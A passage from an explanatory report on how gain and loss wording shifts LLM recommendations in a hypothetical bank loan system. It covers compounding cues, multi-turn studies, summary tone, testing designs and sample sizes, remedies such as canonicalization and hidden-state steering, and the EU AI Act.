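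The balance between exploiting and correcting also depends on who writes the text. If the city's template sets the frame, bidders can't choose it, and repeatability mostly helps the auditor. If bidders describe their own offers, each bidder needs to find only one wording that works, while the city has to look for every such wording.

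## How do several framing pressures add up in a deployed system?

A model usually reads other text besides a bidder's description before it decides. Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend approving or declining loans, and a loan officer reads each recommendation before signing off. A frame can enter this process at seven points.

| Entry point | Who chooses the words | Two ways to put the same facts |
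|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The bank's developers | "Approve applicants who will probably repay" / "Decline applicants who probably won't repay" |
| Form template | Whoever designed the form | "Payments on time: 92%" / "Payments late: 8%" |
| User's message | The loan officer | "Should we approve this?" / "Should we decline this?" |
| Retrieved document | The author of the lending policy | "Nine in ten such borrowers repay" / "One in ten such borrowers defaults" |
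| Tool output | The credit agency's programmers | "Chance of repayment: 88%" / "Risk of default: 12%" |
| Earlier turns | The officer and the model | "In work for 11 of the past 12 months" / "Out of work for one of the past 12 months" |
| Summary for the officer | The model | "Will probably repay (88%)" / "Carries a 12% risk of default" |

The summary affects the officer, and everything else in the table affects the model. No one person writes all seven texts, so the bank may never compare them. A real system also contains pressures that change more than the wording, such as the defaults and suggestions that Cherep and colleagues tested.

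### Three small cues

The simplest assumption is that each cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of one answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model recommends declining, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

where $b$ is the log-odds of declining with neutral wording and each $c$ is the effect of one cue. For a model that answers with a single token at temperature 1, the log-odds are just the score for "decline" minus the score for "approve". Suppose $b$ is −1 and each loss wording adds 0.4.

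| Loss wordings | Log-odds of declining | Declines at temperature 1 | Decision at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 27% | Approve |
| 1 | −0.6 | 35% | Approve |
| 2 | −0.2 | 45% | Approve |
| 3 | 0.2 | 55% | Decline |

At temperature zero, none of the three wordings changes the decision alone or in a pair, but all three together reverse it. A bank that checked one entry point at a time on this application would conclude that the wording made no difference.

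The bank would notice more if it tested many applications, such as 200 spread evenly from −10 to +10, as in the earlier example of greedy decoding. At temperature zero, each cue alone reverses four decisions and the three together reverse 12, so the separate effects add up to the correct total. But each cue alone reverses the same four decisions, the ones closest to a tie, so the other eight would look stable in every single-cue test.

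Adding up the effects of the three cues assumes that they don't interact. Two sentences in a prompt may together shift the scores by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

| How the three cues combine | Log-odds of declining | Declines at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| They add | 0.2 | 55% |
| One favours approval instead | −0.6 | 35% |
| Each has half the effect of the one before | −0.3 | 43% |
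| They add, and each pair contributes another 0.3 | 1.1 | 75% |

Cues tend to cancel out when different people choose them independently. If each of the six texts that reach the model is equally likely to add or subtract 0.4, only 7 of the 64 possible combinations (11%) reverse the decision. But the bank's consistent house style would make the problem worse if one style guide set the wording of all six texts, because the model would decline this application whenever the guide favoured loss wordings.

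Cues may also saturate, so that a second mention of the risk of default has little further effect. Or they may interact, for example if a system prompt about avoiding bad loans makes the model give more weight to the words "risk of default" in a credit report. In the last row of the table, two cues would be enough to reverse the decision.

### A chain of ten steps

An agent might process the application in ten steps, such as reading the form, requesting a credit report and looking up the bank's policy. If changing the frame has a 5% chance of changing the result of each step, and the steps are independent, all ten results stay the same in about 60% of runs (0.95^10). At least one result changes in the other 40%.

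Steps in a chain are rarely independent. The same model usually carries out all of them, the system prompt stays the same, and an application that is close to a tie at one step is likely to be close at the next. Flips therefore cluster in the same runs, so fewer runs contain a flip, even though the average chance per step is still 5%.

| What determines the flips | Runs with at least one flip |
|---|---|
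| Chance, independently at each step | 40% |
| A fifth of cases have a 25% chance at each step, the rest have none | 19% |
| A shared cause that flips all ten steps or none | 5% |

A shared cause leaves the expected number of flips unchanged at half per run but concentrates them in a few runs, as it does with errors across many cases. Every step in those runs is wrong, so later steps are unlikely to catch the error.

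A flipped step also doesn't always change the final recommendation. Suppose each step passes on a provisional "approve" or "decline". If nothing corrects a flip, 40% of final recommendations are wrong. If each later step has a 50% chance of restoring the original answer, perhaps because it rereads the application, only about 9% are wrong. So the chain's reliability depends heavily on whether later steps receive the original facts or only what an earlier step wrote about them.

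### Repeating the frame in a conversation

None of the studies described here placed gain and loss wordings at several points in one deployed system and compared their combined effect with their separate effects. The cues in the formula therefore have no measured values, and there is no direct evidence that their effects add. Research on longer conversations comes closest to such a test.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials and asked positive or negative questions about the treatment, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model classified each answer by whether it implied that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the medical outcome, or left the effect uncertain. As a baseline, they compared two answers to the same positive question.

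| | Agreement, same question twice | Agreement, positive and negative questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

Because the extra disagreement is the square of the framing gap, the underlying shift grew proportionally less than the figures in the last column. It grew from roughly 17 to 28 points, if the negative questions were as noisy as the positive ones and the shifts were between two answers. The difference generally increased from turn to turn, except in GPT-5.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, a small medical model.

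The increase could come from the claims and social pressure added in later turns, as well as from repeating the frame. In the second turn, the patient mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials. The patient then asks the model to confirm that the treatment is safe or dangerous, depending on the frame, and finally thanks it for recommending or advising against the treatment, whatever the model said. The conversations also open with the question about effectiveness, which was the most sensitive to framing when Yun and colleagues asked it on its own. Part of the contrast between single questions and conversations may therefore come from the choice of question. The increase within conversations is better evidence that repetition matters, but it could still come from the stronger pressure in the later turns.

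Yun and colleagues also varied the language style along with the frame, for example by replacing "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "womb cancer". The frame changed the log-odds of agreement by about the same amount in plain and technical language. This rules out a large interaction between frame and style, but it is a weak test of whether their effects add up, because plain language had no detectable effect on its own.

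Models can also abandon correct answers when a user keeps suggesting wrong ones. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes this effect on medical questions as a "conversation tax". A small chance of giving in at each turn adds up, as it does over the loan agent's ten steps, although suggesting a wrong answer isn't reframing. The study counts an answer as surviving only if the model has kept it at every turn so far, so the survival rate cannot rise even if the model later returns to the right answer.

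### When an earlier message reduces bias

Simple addition also fails to predict the results of *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026), which tested eight older models for nine biases, including framing. Before each decision, the model saw no earlier message from the user, a neutral message, or a message that displayed one of the nine biases. The table gives the average size of the measured bias for four of the models, where zero means no bias.

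| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Even a neutral message increased the measured bias in seven of the eight models. In most models, a biased message brought it back down, although it should have increased the bias further if the cues added up. In GPT-4o the two effects cancelled out. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious bias in the user's message triggers the resistance that models learn in safety training, but the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

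When a user displayed a particular bias, the model also did not become especially prone to it. The only bias that earlier messages increased consistently across models was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. So a loan officer who describes everything in terms of losses would not necessarily make the model more sensitive to loss framing in the credit report.

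These results need some caution. Like the Resistance to Framing scale, the measure doesn't account for direction, so a message that only made the answers more erratic could raise the score. The paper also describes the scoring in two ways. The conversations included only one earlier exchange, so Weerasekara and colleagues say it remains open whether the effects compound or reverse in longer ones.

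Earlier questions can change a decision even when nobody intends them as pressure. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares 19 model configurations on decisions about allocating healthcare between two patients. The models allocated at random in 83% of cases when the question was part of a conversation, and in 64% when it stood alone. The paper concludes that the format didn't produce its main findings, since random allocation was the most common choice in both. But the 19-percentage-point difference is as large as many framing effects, and researchers who used a conversation for one frame and a single question for the other could mistake it for a framing effect.

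A complex conversation before a choice can also increase people's bias. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that the effect size of people's bias on one choice problem rose from 0.225 after a simple dialogue to 0.567 after a complex one. If their choices were close to evenly split, that is an increase from about 11 to 28 percentage points. The models predicting these choices didn't reliably reproduce the increase unless their prompts explicitly mentioned mental load. A tired loan officer may therefore be more easily influenced by the wording of a summary, and simulations of loan officers might not show this effect.

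### From one step to the next

A cue can also appear in the model's own reasoning. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) had reasoning models choose whether to answer a question themselves or call a tool for help. Just before the end of a model's reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let the model continue. Everything before that sentence was identical in both cases.

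The expression of doubt made all nine open models call tools more often on both sets of questions, with a median difference of 20.6 points. In two larger models that Saxena and Upadhyay accessed through commercial services, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the differences were 53 to 70 points. But only 42% of the changes in behavior were appropriate, about 2 points better than random selection. A change was appropriate if the model called the tool on a question it couldn't answer alone, or answered without the tool when it could.

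The inserted sentence is a claim about confidence and doesn't redescribe the options, so this isn't a framing effect. But it shows how strongly one sentence in the middle of a chain can influence the next step. A loan agent that writes a doubtful note after reading "8% late" may request another credit report, which will have its own wording. The first cue could then change which other cues the model sees, and the additive formula doesn't account for that.

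The same could happen between agents. If one agent checks the applicant's credit and another makes the recommendation, the second may see only the first one's notes. It would then inherit the first agent's wording without the original record to compare it with. None of the studies described here follows a gain or loss wording from one agent to another, so they don't show whether the frame would grow, fade or stay the same.

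### Summaries that change the tone

Research on summaries covers part of such a handover. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average.

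Most of these changes were to or from "neutral". Direct reversals between positive and negative occurred in less than 1% of the interviews and roughly 2% to 4% of the reviews, depending on the model. The most common change was from positive to neutral for reviews and from negative to neutral for interviews. A summary therefore often weakened the tone of the original, so in a chain it might partly cancel an earlier frame. The interviews also went from neutral to negative in 7% to 9% of cases, so a summarizing step can introduce a frame too.

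The labels probably exaggerate how often the tone changed. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 5% of the texts at random, nearly 10% of the pairs would appear to change in tone when they hadn't. Some of the changes may also be reasonable. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a reader who wants to know whether the customer was satisfied might find the negative summary more accurate.

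Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change of tone would influence readers but did not test it.

### The person who reads the summary

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI summaries of customer reviews influenced 278 Americans. For each of four products, including a camera and a dog leash, participants read the product description and rated the product. They then read the summary followed by the reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary, and rated the product again after each. Wang and colleagues edited Amazon's real summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each.

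The regression gives the following average shifts towards the summary, on a five-point scale of how people felt about the product.

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Negative summaries influenced people much more than positive ones, especially people who read the summary first. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who already likes a product can't rate it much higher. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews moved people's ratings roughly twice as far as the summary did. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary influenced them.

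The two versions of each summary made opposite claims, for example that the camera's autofocus was fast or slow, so these shifts aren't framing effects. A summary that only rewords the same facts would probably have less influence. The results still suggest that a loan officer is better protected if they read the application before the model's summary, since an officer who reads only the summary can't use the application to correct it.

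Advice from a model can also make a person less biased, even when both receive the same biased text. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) reports a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some made their decisions alone, while others had to send a message to Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. The model's instructions included the question with the same biasing details the person saw.

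| Bias | What the trial measured | No AI | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra people keeping an inferior meeting room after paying $300 instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people abandoning the more reliable taxi route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Increase in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a high random number | 24,000 | 2,000 |
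| Decoy effect | Drop in the share choosing a cheap subscription when a clearly inferior third option appears | 10 points | 30 points |

The advice reduced three of the biases but made the decoy effect larger. When the inferior option was present, the model could correctly explain that this option was there to make the expensive subscription look better, and still recommend the expensive subscription as the most logical choice. Advice that names a bias may therefore still pass it on, and the explanation can make the recommendation sound more trustworthy.

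The benefits didn't last. When people solved new sunk-cost and decoy problems without the model, those who had received its advice earlier were no less biased than those who hadn't. People who could choose whether to consult the model also showed smaller changes than those who had to.

Uneven dropout makes all of these comparisons less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished the trial, compared with only 70% in the group that had to use it. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this difference could substantially shrink some of the results or even reverse them. The trial also did not test gain and loss wordings, so it can't show whether a loan officer who reads "12% risk of default" would correct a model that had reacted to those words or react to them too.

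## How should a system be tested for framing, and what reduces it?

The bank can measure how wording affects its loan system by submitting each application in both a gain and a loss wording and comparing the recommendations. The comparison is useful only if the two versions are otherwise identical and the bank knows how often recommendations change when the wording stays the same.

### A test for the loan system

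1. Pick past applications, including some close calls and some where the right decision is clear.
2. Write each application in a gain and a loss wording, with at least two paraphrases of each.
3. Have people check that all versions state the same facts.
4. Put the options in both orders.
5. Send every version through the whole system, just as a customer's application would go through it.
6. Run each text at least twice.
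7. Compare how often the recommendation changes when the frame changes, when only the paraphrase changes and when nothing changes.

The safest method is to generate all versions of a scenario from one record. Zhang and colleagues stored each scenario as a set of fields, such as the action, its benefit, its downside and the uncertain outcome, and used fixed templates to turn the fields into text. A program confirmed that the two percentages in each gain-loss pair were exact complements. Two people then reviewed all 240 scenarios for differences in facts, consequences or severity between versions, and sent any that failed back for revision and another review.

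Checking the arithmetic would not catch every problem. "Payments on time: 92%" and "Payments late: 8%" add up to 100%, but someone who reads only the first doesn't know whether the other payments came late or never came. "Payments not on time: 8%" is a better match. A language model is also a weak substitute for human checkers. When Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and three people score their rewrites, the model's scores correlated with the people's at 0.75 to 0.81 for qualities such as naturalness, but at only 0.62 for whether the rewrite had kept the facts. Keeping the facts matters most in a framing test.

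The test needs both orders of the options because a preference for one position can hide a framing effect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, when chance would give 36.8%. The bank should separately report the results for the order it actually uses.

Tests should cover the model together with the other texts it reads, since those texts can carry frames too. Testers should submit each version as a new application, with no trace of the others. They should keep the bank's usual temperature setting and record which version of the model answered, though recording this can be difficult with an outside service. Chandramouli and Gernand reached three of their models through a router, and their logs don't show which company's servers handled each request.

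The bank should also count unusable answers. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, only 81 of 20,160 expected responses were missing or invalid, too few to matter. But if an invalid answer sends an application to the back of a queue, a wording that produces more invalid answers affects customers even if it changes no recommendations.

Suppose the bank finds that the recommendation changes in 4% of pairs when the text is identical, in 9% when only the paraphrase differs and in 21% when the frame differs. Changing the frame then has an effect 12 percentage points larger than ordinary rewording. If paraphrases also changed 21% of recommendations, the system would be sensitive to wording in general, and correcting the gain and loss terms would not solve the problem.

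The bank should decide how to combine the results before it sees them. Chandramouli and Gernand calculated their gaps in two ways. GPT-4o never met their criterion for a small gap when they gave every topic equal weight in each frame. It did meet the criterion with three and four cards when they pooled all the versions, which gave the original scenarios three times the weight of the mirrored ones. They reported both results, but a bank that chose its method afterwards could pick the more favorable one.

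### Testing several cues together

Changing one text at a time can miss a combined effect, as in the earlier loan example, where three loss wordings reversed a decision that none of them reversed alone. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. With two wordings each, three cues give eight combinations, and the six texts that reach the bank's model give 64.

*SameFact* provides a real example of what a one-at-a-time test can miss. *SameFact* (2026) describes an experiment that varied both the framing and the set of choices, and measured how sensitive a model's first action was under each combination. These are the results for the model Mistral:

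| Change from the starting version | Sensitivity of the first action |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 points |
| Framing only | 35.1 points |
| Choices only | 19.9 points |
| Both | 44.8 points |

Made separately, the two changes reduced the sensitivity by 3.1 and 18.3 points. If these reductions added together, making both changes would leave a sensitivity of 16.8 points, but the actual figure was 28 points higher. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also defines a combined effect as the difference between the actual result and the one predicted by adding the separate effects.

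A factorial design also gets more information from the same number of runs. If the bank spreads 800 runs evenly over all eight combinations of three cues, it can compare 400 runs with 400 for each cue. If it instead divides them evenly among a starting version and three versions with one change each, each comparison has only 200 runs on either side.

With many cues, the bank can test a balanced fraction of the combinations, but it then can't tell some effects apart, a problem statisticians call aliasing. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes aliasing as an important limit of an experiment that used 16 of 32 combinations to study five changes to how a model is built.

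A fraction of the three-cue test shows how aliasing arises. Suppose the bank tests only the four combinations with an even number of loss wordings:

| System prompt | Form | Credit report |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Gain | Loss | Loss |
| Loss | Gain | Loss |
| Loss | Loss | Gain |

In this fraction, the form and the credit report match whenever the system prompt uses gain wording and differ whenever it uses loss wording. If the model reacts to whether those two texts match, the result will look like an effect of the system prompt. The fraction also leaves out the combination of three loss wordings, the only one that reversed the decision in the earlier example. With three cues, the bank should run all eight combinations. With six, the 32 combinations that have an even number of loss wordings are a reasonable choice. They include the version with all six loss wordings, and the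 joint effect of any two cues is mixed only with the joint effect of the other four, which testers usually assume to be small.

Testers have to be able to vary each cue separately. *Green Shielding* (2026) recommends realistic features of a user's prompt that don't depend on other features. The confidence with which a user states a mistaken belief doesn't qualify, because it can vary only in prompts that contain such a belief. Each cue should also have several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which concerns how models respond when a user suggests a false answer, describes repeating a factorial test with three families of prompts and averaging the results. The average still leaves uncertainty about untested wordings.

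Combining frames doesn't always change more decisions than using one alone. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, rewriting a scenario to emphasize a value changed 39.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions. When the rewrite also used vivid wording, 28.1% changed, and when it used short-term and long-term wording, 30.6% changed. The cases may have differed between these tests, so the frames didn't necessarily weaken each other.

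### How many applications?

Let $p$ be the probability that the system approves an application under the gain wording and $q$ the probability under the loss wording. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs approximately this many independent runs in each frame:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}{(p-q)^2}$$

| Approved (gain / loss) | Gap | Runs per frame |
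|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 20 points | 95 |
| 55% / 45% | 10 points | 390 |
| 52.5% / 47.5% | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 95% / 85% | 10 points | 140 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a 10-point effect of one cue takes 780 runs in total, while detecting that two cues together shift approvals by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects takes about 3,100.

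To detect a 10-point gap, the bank should test 390 different applications, each in both wordings, because it would learn little about other applications by repeating a few.

At temperature zero, repeats add even less, and the number of applications needed depends on how many recommendations flip in each direction. If the loss wording changes 15% of applications from "approve" to "decline" and 5% the other way, the gap is 10 points and about 155 applications are enough to detect it. A few repeats are still worthwhile to check that the system gives the same answer twice.

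### When is a gap small enough?

A test with too few runs can miss a large gap, so finding no significant gap doesn't show that the gap is small. An equivalence test can show this, because it requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a threshold set in advance. Chandramouli and Gernand used a threshold of 10 points in either direction. GPT-4.1 passed with four cards, because its gap was 4 points and the upper end of its 95% interval was 9.4. GPT-4o's result was inconclusive, because its gap was 6 points and its interval extended beyond 10.

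The results depended largely on the choice of threshold. Of the 24 combinations of model and card limit, two passed at the 10-point threshold. Six would have passed at 15 points, and none at 5.

The threshold should depend on how much harm a changed decision can do and how many decisions the system makes. If the bank handles 10,000 applications a year, a 10-point gap means that switching the wording on every form would change the number of approvals by 1,000. That gap would be hard to defend in a system that refuses mortgages, but it may be tolerable in one that only decides which applications staff read first, since every applicant still gets a full review.

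A stricter threshold requires a larger test. If the true gap is zero and the system approves about half of the applications, an 80% chance of passing requires about 525 runs per frame with a 10-point threshold, 2,100 with a 5-point threshold, and 13,000 with a 2-point threshold. The bank should also set a limit on the flip rate, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the average gap.

If the system replaces loan officers, the bank should give them the same test. For example, 20 officers could each decide 40 applications in random order, half in gain wording and half in loss wording. Each application would go to some officers in gain wording and to others in loss wording. A few officers could decide some of the applications again weeks later to show how much their decisions vary. Without testing the officers, the bank can't tell whether the system is more sensitive to framing than they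 are. But a system that does better than the officers could still fail the bank's threshold. If officers will keep signing off on recommendations, the test should include their final decisions, because those affect the customer.

### Stating both probabilities

The simplest remedy is canonicalization, which here means always stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues compared it with instructing the model to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the text used positive or negative terms. They tested both methods on the same 32 scenarios and three models as in their repeated-run test.

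| Prompt | Recommendation changed between frames | Extra risk rating under loss wording (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| With both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure both become the same sentence, so the model reads identical gain and loss prompts. The remaining 6.7% is how often the model gives different answers to the same prompt, and it is close to the 7.1% that Zhang and colleagues measured by repeating the same text. The experiment shows that canonicalization removes this framing effect when a program has the numbers and controls the wording, but not that software can find and rewrite every frame in ordinary text.

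The bank can easily apply this remedy to its own form and to the credit agency's figures. A few lines of code could replace either "Payments on time: 92%" or "Payments not on time: 8%" with a standard sentence that gives both figures. An applicant's letter is harder, since a model that rewrites it may introduce a frame of its own. The standard sentence must also put one figure first. If the model gives that figure more weight, its recommendations will be consistent but biased, so the bank should also test the sentence with the figures in reverse order. Complete descriptions may also help loan officers who read the same file, though people in DeKay's experiment still showed a gap of 10 points when given them.

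### Instructions and internal corrections

Telling a model to disregard the wording has produced mixed results. When Hwang and colleagues instructed three small models to evaluate the case objectively, the models' flip rates rose from 22–32% to 51–53%. They conclude that existing fixes of this kind make framing effects worse. But a model choosing at random between two options would also flip half of the time, and the rate rose to about 50% even for vivid wording, which had barely any effect before. They also note in the appendix that such prompts often shifted the models' original answers. If they compared the new answers with ones given without the instruction, the flips would include the effect of the instruction itself.

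In the same paper, a general instruction to rely on values reduced flips in all three models when it was in the system prompt. It mostly failed when it came just before or after the case, so the position of an instruction can matter as much as its content.

Hwang and colleagues also propose an internal correction called VALIGN, which changes the model's hidden state, the numbers that represent the text partway through its calculation. It works in three steps:

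1. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to judge by its core values.
2. The software adds a "value direction" to the hidden state. It obtains this direction beforehand by asking the model what values guide its decisions and recording its internal state.
3. The software removes the parts of the hidden state that changed most when researchers made the wording more vivid or altered its time horizon.

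| Model | Flip rate, no correction | General instruction in system prompt | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN did best in every row, but for Qwen it was only about one point better than the instruction. It also reduced flips on Llama when frames were combined, from 28.1% to 15.7% in one combination and from 30.6% to 12.8% in the other.

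The greater consistency sometimes came with lower accuracy. On medical triage questions, accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 8.2 points. On conflicts between social roles, it rose for Qwen but fell by 5 to 14 points for Llama, and by almost 19 points for Mistral under value-tinted wording. With a bank that measured only flips, all of these changes would have looked like improvements.

Huang and colleagues found similar trade-offs with other biases. Their prompts made models much less dependent on the order of the options, but slightly reduced accuracy on judgment problems such as anchoring and sunk costs. Adjusting the models' internal states reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. It barely harmed Llama's general abilities but lowered Qwen's by up to 19 points. Both internal methods require access to the model's calculations, so a bank that uses a commercial model over the internet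 usually can't apply them.

The bank should measure the benefit of any remedy on applications that weren't used to develop it. Zhang and colleagues used eight scenarios for development and 32 others for the results. The bank should also repeat the test after changing the model, the system prompt or the form, since any of these changes could bring the framing effect back.

### Asking twice

The bank could also ask about each application in both frames and send it to a loan officer if the answers imply different decisions. *DeFrame* (2026) includes a prompt that could produce the second question by having a model reverse a yes/no question, so that "Should we approve this?" becomes "Should we decline this?" This check would also expose a model that tends to answer "no" to both.

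Asking twice roughly doubles the cost of running the model, but the officers' time is likely to cost more. If the two answers disagreed as often as in Zhang and colleagues' conversational test, officers would have to review about 3,400 of 10,000 applications, which would take 850 hours at 15 minutes each. About a fifth of those disagreements would be random variation unrelated to the frame. If only 5% of the answers disagreed, the reviews would take 125 hours. It therefore makes sense to standardize the figures first, and to ask twice only about text that code can't rewrite reliably.

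The bank could avoid the reviews with a fixed rule, such as declining whenever the answers disagree. That would make the system consistent, but it would decline every borderline applicant. Averaging the two scores before deciding is fairer if the gain and loss wordings shift the scores equally far in opposite directions, which the bank would have to check.

Agreement between the two answers doesn't prove they are right, especially if the bank reworded only the question and left the system prompt worded in terms of losses. Officers who review a disagreement should read the application first, as with summaries, and then see both figures.

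### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Article 15 would probably cover the bank's system if the applicants are individuals.

Article 15 doesn't mention rewording, specifically require a framing test, or limit how often a decision may differ between two descriptions of the same case. A company could argue that its system performs consistently if its overall accuracy stays the same, even when individual recommendations depend on the wording. But the article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. A recommendation that depends on how an applicant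 phrases a letter could reasonably count as such an inconsistency, so a framing test would be useful evidence of robustness.
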